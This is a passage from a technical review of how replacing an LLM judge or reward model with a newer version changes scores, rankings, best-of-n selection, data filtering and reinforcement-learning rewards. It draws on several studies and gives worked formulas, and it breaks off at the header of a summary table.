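For their own measurements, Zhang and Yang used LLM judges, which they did not train. They compared neighbouring versions from three model lines: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The Qwen and Mistral replacements were the same size as the models they replaced, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. All six models are open-weight, so they could fix the exact weights and rule out unannounced changes by a provider.

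The researchers wanted to test a common belief that newer judges are stricter. Each judge scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, using the same instructions and settings. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness. Of the 348 proposals, 48 formed an anchor set (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the researchers used the other 300 to test whether results on the anchors held more widely. They fixed their analysis plan before each stage.

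| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on anchors, in standard deviations | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Kendall's τ between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

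Newer judges were not reliably stricter. Qwen 3.6 was about half a point more lenient on its scale, and more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals. Zhang and Yang classify this as mainly a level change.

Gemma's average shift of 0.11 is too small to distinguish from zero, but it is misleading because larger shifts in opposite directions largely cancel out. When the researchers split the proposals into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, the middle third 0.20 higher and the strongest third 0.43 higher. A new judge can invalidate an old ranking even if it is better, as Gemma 4 appears to be. Its scores tracked the reviewers' soundness ratings better than those of any other judge in the study (a rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35).

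Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still distinguished between them by writing specific comments on each one. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones, which its predecessor did not do. The failure was in converting assessments into scores. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in scores, but changing the temperature (the randomness of the output) did not.

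The failure did not extend to code. On 48 pieces of code, half of them with a deliberate bug, Mistral Small 3.2 gave its most common score to only 31%, and it separated good code from bad nearly as well as version 3.1 did. Qwen's shift towards leniency shrank to 0.08 standard deviations on code. A shift measured on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to the shift on another.

#### How much of the turnover is noise

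Part of the turnover in the top 30% would have happened even without replacing the judge. These judges sample their answers with some randomness, so the same version can score a proposal differently on a second run. When Qwen 3.5 scored the pool twice, 24% of its top 30% changed. For Qwen 3.6, 29% changed.

Zhang and Yang estimate that replacing the judge added 12 percentage points of turnover beyond this noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These estimates come from a separate calculation that puts total turnover at 34% to 52%, so they can't be subtracted from the percentages in the table. The τ values also show a larger effect for Gemma than for Qwen. For the two Qwen judges, τ was 0.70 and 0.68 between runs of the same version and 0.61 between versions. For the two Gemma judges, it was 0.70 and 0.82 between runs of the same version and 0.51 between versions.

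Mistral's 59% needs careful interpretation. If 93% of proposals share a score, at most 7% can score higher, so the tie-breaking rule must choose more than three quarters of the new top 30% from the tied group. The old Mistral judge was also noisy, with a τ of only 0.34 between its own runs.

#### Whether the judges know different things

A newer judge might score a proposal differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the older and newer versions of the Qwen and Gemma judges the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is compatible with no effect. Lists containing only general facts about the field shrank it at least as much. Sharing background facts therefore did not restore the old scores, but the lists about the proposals covered few of the defects that reviewers had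 found, so the test doesn't rule out an effect from expert evidence.

The judges' written comments suggest that the formula with one fixed $z$ is too simple. For proposals whose score had moved by at least one point, another language model checked whether the old and new comments made the same assessment. The comments agreed in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the remaining cases, the newer judge had usually found different defects. No human checked the model's classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern fits the finding that a single correction could not reconcile the scores.

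### Attempts to convert the old scores

Zhang and Yang tried to predict new scores from old ones with a straight line, $s_{\text{new}} \approx \gamma s_{\text{old}} + \delta$. They fitted the line on 24 anchors, and their target, set in advance, was to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on the other proposals. Instead, the line made the gap larger for both Qwen and Gemma.

The correction made Gemma 3's gap more than 13 times as large. This was partly because Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, which left too little variation to estimate a slope reliably. The fitted slope of 2.5 then produced absurd predictions for proposals with lower scores.

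Fitting the line to more representative anchors removed most of the average gap for Qwen. With 40 random proposals, the line typically removed 76% of the gap, and with 80 it removed 81%. For Gemma, the line fitted to 80 proposals typically removed only 25% of the gap and missed the target in 77% of trials.

Correcting individual scores was harder. Even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between old and new scores only from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen, and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. Zhang and Yang take this as a sign that the replacement affected different proposals differently. The evidence for this is much stronger for Gemma, whose gaps for individual proposals correlated at 0.81 with those from the first run when both versions scored the pool again. Qwen's correlated at only 0.25, so most of the variation in its gaps was noise, which no conversion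 could have removed.

More flexible curves did not solve the problem. For Gemma, every conversion the researchers fitted on 40 anchors predicted the new scores worse than reusing the old ones. Any conversion that preserves the old order leaves the old top 30% unchanged, so it cannot reproduce a new ranking.

Rescoring part of the pool can bring the selection closer to the new judge's. For Qwen, the top 30% by the old scores overlapped by 78% with the new judge's selection. Converting the old scores and combining them with the new judge's scores for the anchors raised the overlap to 83%. With 80 to 150 calls to the new judge and a statistical model for the remaining proposals, the overlap reached 90% to 94%. These figures measure agreement with the new judge, not the quality of the selected proposals. By the reviewers' soundness ratings, the simpler method chose slightly better proposals.

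### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a test that a team can run before a new judge scores anything important. It takes about 200 calls on an anchor set and asks three questions in order:

1. Have the scores collapsed? If more than half fall on one value, or if the averages for sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, the team should not deploy the new judge.
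2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run, the team should rescore its items or keep the old judge.
3. Have decisions changed? If the versions disagree about whether to accept more than 10% of the anchors, the team should convert the old scores.

The researchers set these limits after seeing most of their data, so they ran a fresh test of the limits for collapse and for changed decisions on two dated snapshots of OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the 48 anchors, giving an average score of 5.25 compared with 5.96 from the older model, but it still clearly separated sound proposals from flawed ones. The two models disagreed about whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors, so the audit recommended conversion.

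A larger check on 220 other proposals supported the recommendation but showed that the anchors had understated the change. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the models disagreed on 33% of accept decisions. Converting the old scores with a rising step function fitted to the anchors cut the disagreement to 19%. For Gemma, however, the anchors had overstated the average shift. A small set chosen to include clear successes and failures can reveal a broken judge and still give a poor estimate of the average shift on other items.

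The test with OpenAI's models omitted the check on rank order, which would have changed the diagnosis. On the anchors, τ was 0.85 between the two snapshots, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of the same snapshot. Under the published rule, the team should have rescored its items or kept the old judge. Qwen would have failed the same check, although Zhang and Yang treat its change as mainly one of level. The rule allows no margin, so almost any new version is likely to fail. A team using the audit would have to decide how much extra reordering it can tolerate.

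In a second test, on a switch from DeepSeek's cheaper "flash" model to its "pro" model, the pro model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, and conversion was again the recommendation. The researchers did not follow this up on a larger pool. In simulations with smaller anchor sets, about 24 anchors were enough to recognise a working judge, provided the set included both sound and flawed proposals. Results near a limit were less stable, and with fewer anchors the diagnosis for the GPT pair matched the full audit only about 70% of the time.

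Five replacements are too few to show how often judges change in each way. Four of the five involved models from the same line or, with GPT, two consecutive snapshots, and switching between developers' model lines tends to cause larger changes. Across the twelve possible switches between the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges, the median τ was 0.30 and the top 30% changed by 40% to 77%. Providers can also change how they run a dated snapshot, so the results for OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models are less controlled than the others.

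### Accuracy after a replacement

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked whether a replacement judge makes better choices, rather than whether its scores match the old ones. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. In most tests, they had a judge choose the better of two responses and compared its choice with a reference label.

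Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a clear improvement after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the next size up, with 4 billion. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between these two models on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading pairs. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest on another benchmark, PandaLM. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

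Two judges that are each right about 80% of pairs can still disagree on as many as 40% of them, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. Yang and colleagues use a statistical test that compares the number of pairs only the old judge got right with the number only the new judge got right. If the two numbers match, the test finds no difference, however large they are. The MiniMax results therefore show no reliable gain in accuracy, but a team that swapped one release for another could still get different results.

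Judges also differ in how sensitive they are to presentation. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses on LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and the MiniMax judges changed theirs on 12% to 15%. A team that always shows its own model's response first could see its results shift after an upgrade only because the new judge is less sensitive to order.

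Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied judges trained specifically to compare responses, which makes them more like trained reward models. They divided the models that wrote the responses into two groups. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems on a single attempt, and the stronger, mostly newer ones 42% to 50%. The researchers trained judges on responses from one group and tested them on both, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question.

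On these maths problems, every judge trained on the weaker models' responses was less accurate on the stronger models' responses. Retraining on the stronger models' responses consistently improved accuracy on them, which suggests that the age of the training data mattered. The drop alone wouldn't have shown this, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Judges trained on the stronger models' responses were about as accurate on the weaker models' responses as judges trained on those responses, and sometimes more accurate. Training first on the weaker and then on the stronger models' responses made accuracy more even across the two.

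Singh and colleagues call good performance on older responses "backward compatibility". Their result is encouraging for a team that wants to rescore an archive with its new judge. But the term means more in software, where a backward-compatible update keeps existing uses working. A judge can be accurate on old responses and still choose differently from its predecessor, and a test of pairwise choices does not measure score levels.

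### From judges to trained reward models

Of the evidence from judges, the finding that replacing a scorer changes rankings applies best to reward models. Reward models trained on the same comparisons rank answers differently when their base models differ, and even repeating a training recipe changes some rankings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's retrained models agreed with the originals on 81% to 85% of within-prompt orderings, which would correspond to a τ of about 0.62 to 0.70 if there were no ties. That is close to the 0.61 between the two Qwen judges, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so these ranking changes don't come from the sampling noise that affects judges.

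Score levels are likely to change more when a reward model trained on preferences is replaced than when a judge is. Both versions of a judge are given the same instructions about what to reward, which keeps the level roughly constant. Bradley-Terry reward models have no such reference, and the Skywork releases differed by 21 points. Reward models trained on ratings should hold their level more as judges do, as long as the ratings keep their meaning. The judge study used a single set of instructions for all its proposals, so its main results can't be used to tell whether offsets vary between prompts. The nearest evidence comes from comparing proposals with code, where Qwen's shift was clear on one and almost absent on the other.

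Changes in resolution would look different in a reward model. The Mistral judge's scores collapsed onto one whole number, but a reward head returns a decimal, so exact ties are rare. The equivalent failure would be score gaps too small to distinguish from error. Counting ties would miss this, so a team would have to check whether the scores of known good and bad answers still differ clearly relative to the spread within each group, as the audit does with its sound and flawed anchors.

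The audit would also need a different baseline for measuring changes in order among reward models. A judge's rankings can vary between runs of the same version, so running it twice shows how much variation is normal. A reward model returns the same ranking each time, so a team would have to train it again with a different random seed to learn how much reordering is normal, which costs far more than running a judge again.

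## Best-of-n, data filtering and reinforcement learning under a changed scale

Plain best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores for each prompt. Suppose a retrained reward model changes each old score $s$ for prompt $x$ to $h_x(s)$, where $h_x$ is an increasing function that can differ between prompts. If $s_1 > s_2$, then $h_x(s_1) > h_x(s_2)$, so best-of-n picks the same response. Shifting the scores, stretching the scale or applying a nonlinear increasing function therefore doesn't affect the choice. The choice can change only if responses change order or if scores that used to differ become equal.

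### Best-of-n with a new scorer

LLM judges behave as this argument predicts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, recalibrated five judges with a function that never reverses the order of two scores. Across all prompts, the correlation between the judges' scores and the reference labels rose by about 23% on average, but the quality of the responses they picked from each set of four hardly changed.

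In the main experiment, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-4 selection achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help choose among responses to the same prompt.

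Ties were also a problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to two thirds of the response pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare the two responses directly, on a separate set of pairs, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. However, direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four responses. The ties still show that a new judge with coarser scores could harm best-of-n without putting any pair in the wrong order.

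When retraining reorders responses, best-of-n returns different answers, which may be just as good. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same preference pairs, some by regression on ratings and others with the Bradley-Terry loss. The two kinds of model ordered 21% of pairs of responses to the same prompt differently. Yet when each was used to pick the best of four responses, the average human ratings of the picks differed by 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

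### Stopping when an answer is good enough

A fixed $n$ wastes computing power on easy prompts, so some systems keep sampling until a response scores above a cutoff $t$. Others return the best of $n$ responses only if its score exceeds $t$, and otherwise return nothing or pass the request to a person. Unlike plain best-of-$n$, both methods depend on the absolute level of the scores.

Suppose a system samples responses to a prompt until one scores at least 1, and the scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of responses pass, so the system needs 6.3 samples on average. If a retrained reward model scores every response one point lower, the responses and their ranking stay the same, but only 2.3% pass and the average rises to 44 samples. If the system instead gave up after 16 samples, the change would raise its chance of returning nothing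 from 6% to 69%.

The cutoff can also apply to a probability. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a system that returns the first answer whose estimated probability of being correct meets the cutoff. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the system needed about two answers per prompt to beat majority voting with any number of answers. A cutoff of 0.9 should carry over to a new version of the model that estimates the probability if both versions are well calibrated on the prompts in use.

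#### Cutoffs that adapt to the prompt

A fixed cutoff works badly even with a single version of a reward model, because typical scores vary widely between prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, therefore measure each response against others to the same prompt. Their method estimates $\kappa$, the 99th percentile of the prompt's scores, from the responses sampled so far. It then converts a score $v$ into an "acceptance rate":

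$$A(v) = \min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\ 1\right\} = \min\{2\,\sigma(v-\kappa),\ 1\}.$$

A response at or above $\kappa$ gets a rate of 1, and a response one point below gets 0.54. The system stops when the expected improvement from another response is too small to justify generating it. In a simpler variant, it stops when the best response so far reaches a target rate.

Adding a constant to every score for the prompt moves $v$ and $\kappa$ equally, so the acceptance rate stays the same. Doubling the scores puts the response that was one point below $\kappa$ two points below it, and its acceptance rate falls to 0.24. A system with a fixed target would then sample for longer, although the responses are no worse.

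Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For target rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than ordinary best-of-n to reach the same average acceptance rate. The acceptance rate comes from the reward model, so the test doesn't show whether people would find the answers equally good.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, remove the scale as well as the offset. They convert each score to $F_x(s)$, the probability that another response to the same prompt would score lower. An increasing function moves a score and its competitors together, so it leaves this probability unchanged. Their system draws one batch of responses, then decides whether a second batch is worth the cost and the wait. If the best response so far has the value $u = F_x(s)$, the expected improvement from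 $N$ more responses is

$$\int_u^1 \big(1-t^N\big)\,dt = (1-u) - \frac{1-u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

For eight more responses, this gives 0.39 if $u$ is 0.5 and 0.03 if $u$ is 0.9. The formula contains no reward points, so a team can keep the same cost settings when it changes the reward model. But the system has to estimate $u$ from a few scores, using a statistical model fitted to scores for other prompts, so the team should refit that statistical model after retraining the reward model.

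Other stopping rules are robust to different changes in scale. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a cutoff of 1.25 times the median score in a calibration sample. If a new version of the reward model doubles every score, the recalculated cutoff also doubles and the same responses pass. If the new version instead adds 10 points to every score, a median of 4 becomes 14 and the cutoff rises from 5 to 17.5, equivalent to 7.5 on the old scale. If the median is negative, the cutoff falls below it and most responses pass.

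*AdaBoN* (2025) adapts the number of responses to each prompt within a fixed budget. If a system divides such a budget among prompts according to the expected improvement in score, prompt-dependent offsets cancel out. Doubling all scores doubles every expected improvement, so the division stays the same. If the system instead weighed expected improvement against a fixed penalty per response, doubling the scores would make more sampling seem worthwhile.

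#### Rejecting every answer

A percentile cannot show whether an answer is acceptable, because the best of many bad answers still has a high percentile. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by changing the training data. Their annotators can choose one of the responses or reject them all. The reward model gives rejection a score of 0, and the score of a response is then

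$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{P(\text{annotator chooses } y)}{P(\text{annotator rejects all})}.$$

A positive score means that annotators are more likely to choose the response than to reject all the responses offered. This zero point fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every score for a prompt, which ordinary preference data don't determine. Two versions trained on the same annotators' choices should therefore agree on which responses score above zero.

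The system samples in small batches and can stop once a response passes the cutoff. In an experiment on one simple task, the sentiment of film reviews, a cautious setting returned 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-n, and a fast setting cut the average time by over 22%.

Retraining can still move the zero point if the mix of training examples changes. Rho and Lee give a formula for the error caused by rebalancing the data. Suppose annotators reject every response in 40% of cases, and the team removes enough of these cases to reduce their share to 20%. Every response then scores about one point too high, since $\log(0.8/0.6) - \log(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.98$. Stricter annotators would move the zero point in the other direction. The NVIDIA dataset that Wang and colleagues describe also had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but the team used that label only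 to remove examples.

### Filtering data by cutoff or by share

A team that filters a dataset can keep all responses that score above a fixed cutoff, or it can keep a fixed share, such as the top 30%. If a new version of the reward model turns every score $s$ into $as+b$, with $a>0$, the ranking doesn't change, so the top 30% stays the same. A cutoff $t$ keeps the same responses only if the team moves it to $at+b$. If the offset varies by prompt, neither rule is guaranteed to keep the same responses. In the earlier two-prompt example, the top two answers came from one prompt before the offsets and from the other prompt after them.

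Keeping a fixed share of responses, such as the top 30%, is safe only if the same version of the reward model scores the whole pool. If an old version scored half of the pool and a new version that adds three points to every score scored the rest, nearly all of the top 30% would come from the second half, whatever the quality of its responses, assuming scores normally vary by about one point. A fixed share also keeps 30% of the responses even when the whole pool is poor.

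The share of responses above a cutoff can change a great deal on different data, even when the reward model stays the same. For each of six released reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the models and about 32% for the sixth.

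These cutoffs did not necessarily fail on HelpSteer2. The responses they kept there had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, close to the 3.17 to 3.38 on the original half of HelpSteer. But the share of kept responses with a rating below 2 rose from at most 3.1% to between 3.4% and 8.5%. The two collections used different raters and instructions, so the ratings are only roughly comparable. If a team changes its reward model and its data together, it cannot tell whether the model or the data caused a change in the number of responses kept. To separate the two effects, it needs to score the same responses with both versions of the model.

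### The Poolwise study

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to measure how well a reward model selects responses from a pool covering many prompts. A team supplies the responses, the model's scores, a separate measure of quality such as human ratings, and the number of responses to keep. Poolwise selects the highest-scoring responses and reports their average quality. It separately reports the model's accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt.

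The main pool contained 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts, four per prompt, with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Keeping the top 30% left 454 responses. A random selection averaged 2.83, and a perfect one would have averaged 3.73. The responses selected by the six released reward models averaged 3.20 to 3.33.

All six models selected worse responses after the researchers subtracted from each score the average score of the prompt's twelve reference responses, which two small language models had written. The subtraction does not change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so the losses below come entirely from comparing responses to different prompts.

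| Reward model | Training data | Share of selection replaced | Average rating of responses added | Average rating of responses removed | Change in average rating of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | preferences | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | preferences | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | preferences | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM 8B | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
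| ArmoRM 8B | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, this is $0.50 \times (2.65-3.31) = -0.33$. The preference-trained models lost at least as much as most of the rating-trained ones, although the preference loss does not determine the overall score level for each prompt. The comparison between the groups is weak because each has only three models and the training data differed.

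Better comparison across prompts would also have helped the most. Keeping each model's ranking within prompts but choosing the ideal number of responses from each prompt would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06 points. A reward model update that improves within-prompt accuracy can therefore do little for this kind of filtering.

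Similar losses appeared when the researchers kept 10% or 70% of the pool. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, subtracting the reference averages lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, five of the six models did worse, though one of those losses could be due to chance, and the sixth, ArmoRM, did not change measurably. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 rating points on HelpSteer.

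#### What the results imply for retraining

Subtracting reference averages is more destructive than retraining because it removes prompt levels without replacing them, whereas a retrained model might have different levels that are just as informative. The losses in the table therefore show how much useful prompt levels help, and are not estimates of the loss from retraining.

The small models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained themselves come closer to real updates. In the earlier comparison, the models that learned no prompt averages selected a worse set, even though they ranked responses best within prompts. This gap appeared at both model sizes and with all five random seeds. In a related experiment on HelpSteer2 preference pairs, replacing correct averages with shuffled ones changed 27% to 34% of the selection. The responses that entered the selection had average ratings of 2.83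 to 2.98, compared with 3.06 to 3.27 for those that left it.

Best-of-n tests would not have revealed the largest of these differences. The regression and Bradley-Terry models differed by 0.02 points on their best-of-four picks, but by 0.18 points when they selected the top 30% of the pool. A team could switch from one to the other, see no change in best-of-n quality, and end up with a worse dataset.

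Retraining with the same recipe did much less harm. The retrained models that agreed with the originals on only 81% to 85% of within-prompt orderings selected responses of almost the same quality. The average rating was about 0.02 points lower in one case and higher in the other. The experiment used one model size and did not change the data or base model, so it represents the mildest kind of update.

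A better selection may also matter less than the ratings suggest. The researchers trained policies on two filtered datasets, one selected by raw scores and the other by scores minus reference averages. The datasets shared fewer than half of their responses, but LLM judges found no difference between the resulting policies. The test was preliminary, and the judges often gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two answers changed, so it doesn't show that the policies were equally good.

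### Training scores to compare across prompts

*WildReward* is an attempt to make one cutoff work for every prompt. Its training data come from real conversations, where a language model classified users' next messages into grades from 1, an explicit rejection of the answer, to 4, explicit satisfaction. The pipeline discarded answers that drew no clear reaction, leaving about 186,000 examples. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer's grade $g$ exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and its score is

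$$R = 1 + P(g>1) + P(g>2) + P(g>3).$$

This is the expected grade. As with regression on ratings, training pushes back against prompt-dependent offsets.

*WildReward* tested its model on 948 other conversations, each with a single answer that the user had received well or badly. The test measured how often a well-received answer outscored a badly received one, even though the two usually answered different prompts. The model did clearly better than several Bradley-Terry reward models, but the test labels came from the same process as its training labels, which gave it an advantage over models trained on other data.

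Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested *WildReward* independently. On their HelpSteer pool, its 8-billion-parameter version selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models. *WildReward* predicts users' reactions well, but this gave it no advantage in selecting responses that paid annotators found helpful.

Scores that are comparable across prompts may not be comparable across versions of the reward model. The expected grade depends on how often users in the training data express satisfaction and on how the language model classifies their messages. If a new version learns from users who are more easily pleased, it can give the same answers higher scores. To compare versions, a developer would need to keep the users and the classification consistent, or measure how much the scores shift.

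### Reinforcement learning with one reward

In the standard set-up, with its penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_1$, the best possible policy for each prompt has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_1(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

$\pi^*$ is the best policy because the objective for the prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

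Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for the prompt multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. Offsets that depend only on the prompt therefore leave the best policy unchanged. Doubling the scores turns $e^{r/\beta}$ into $e^{2r/\beta} = e^{r/(\beta/2)}$, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

For example, suppose the starting policy writes two responses equally often, their scores differ by one point, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy writes the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. If a retrained reward model doubles the gap, that figure rises to 98%. Growing score gaps would therefore weaken the penalty, even with $\beta$ fixed, in methods that retrain the reward model during a run, such as the one by Ackermann and colleagues.

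These results describe the policy at the end of successful training. An offset can still disturb training before then. For instance, if the algorithm uses a separate model to predict each prompt's average reward, a sudden offset makes those predictions wrong until the model adapts.

Reinforcement learning depends on more than how a reward model ranks responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can be worse for training a policy than a less accurate one. A retrained reward model with higher accuracy can therefore improve best-of-n results while making reinforcement learning less effective.

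#### What group normalisation removes

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples $K$ responses to a prompt and compares their rewards with each other. The comparison gives each response an "advantage", which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, set out the standard formula beside a leave-one-out alternative:

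$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma_R+\epsilon}, \qquad A_i^{\text{LOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a new version turns each reward into $aR+b$, the average becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma_R$. The GRPO advantage then stays the same, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, even if $a$ and $b$ differ between prompts. The leave-one-out formula removes $b$ but multiplies the advantage by $a$.

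Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give GRPO advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. GRPO therefore protects training from a change of scale, but it also discards the information that three responses are almost equally good. If the small differences between a new reward model's scores are mostly error, GRPO enlarges that error. If all the rewards in a group are equal, as they often would be with a judge that has come to give every response the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal from rewards.

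The normalisation also affects the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that dividing rewards by their standard deviation amounts to using a penalty weight of $\beta\sigma_R$ with the original rewards. When a new version doubles the rewards, this weight doubles too, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same. The weight shrinks during training because $\sigma_R$ falls as the policy concentrates on one answer. The paper also shows that GRPO doesn't lead to the exponential formula for $\pi^*$ above, so that formula should not be used to predict GRPO's results.

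### Several rewards added together

Developers often combine several rewards, such as those for helpfulness, safety and format. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives the usual formula, $r = \sum_k w_k r_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of component $k$. Multiplying one component by $a$ has the same effect as multiplying its weight by $a$. Retraining one reward model can therefore change the balance between the components even if the weights stay the same.

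| | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum if the helpfulness scale triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Answer B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The new helpfulness model ranks both answers as before, but the less safe one now has the higher sum of helpfulness and safety scores. Even plain best-of-n therefore returns a different answer, although rescaling would not change its choice if it used only one reward.

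GRPO's usual normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it is applied after the rewards are added together. It can remove a factor that multiplies the whole sum, but not one that multiplies a single component. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards has a variance of 14.2, which is about 91% of the total under the square root in GRPO's denominator. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another problem. When components move in opposite directions, their sum can have a very small standard deviation, and dividing by it turns noise into large advantages.

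*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then normalises the result across the training batch. Tripling the helpfulness scale therefore no longer affects the balance between rewards. GDPO also avoided a training collapse that occurred with GRPO on mathematical problems. But like GRPO, it magnifies small differences. If the weights are equal, the difference between safety scores of 0.99 and 1.00 counts as much as the difference between helpfulness scores of 1 and 3.

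*CorrGRPO* changes only the denominator, so that no component dominates it, and keeps the original sum in the numerator. A reward model whose score gaps triple after retraining would therefore still count three times as much as before relative to the other components.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no criteria with unbounded reward model scores. Before reinforcement learning, its developers score many responses from the starting policy and use these scores to put each reward on a common scale. They keep this conversion fixed during training, because averages and spreads that change with the policy can make training unstable. Unlike normalisation within each group, a fixed conversion doesn't enlarge small differences between responses. But it is specific to one version of each reward model, so a team that replaces a component has to recalculate the conversion.

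Another safeguard is to limit how much a less trusted reward can contribute. Wu and colleagues train software agents with a reward of 1 if their code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The policy also compares its own failed attempts at the same task, and the method converts these comparisons into an extra reward between −0.15 and 0.15, so a passing attempt always outscores a failing one, whatever the scale of the underlying judgements. With the extra reward, a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 32.1% to 34.7%. A random extra reward of the same size did not reproduce the gains.

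### Decisions and the changes they survive

The table shows which decisions stay the same when a new version of the reward model scores the same responses differently. "Curved conversion" means a single increasing function that is not a straight line. In the last two rows, the change affects only one component of a sum.

| Decision | Same constant for all scores | Different constant for each prompt | One positive factor | Curved conversion | Reordering within prompts |
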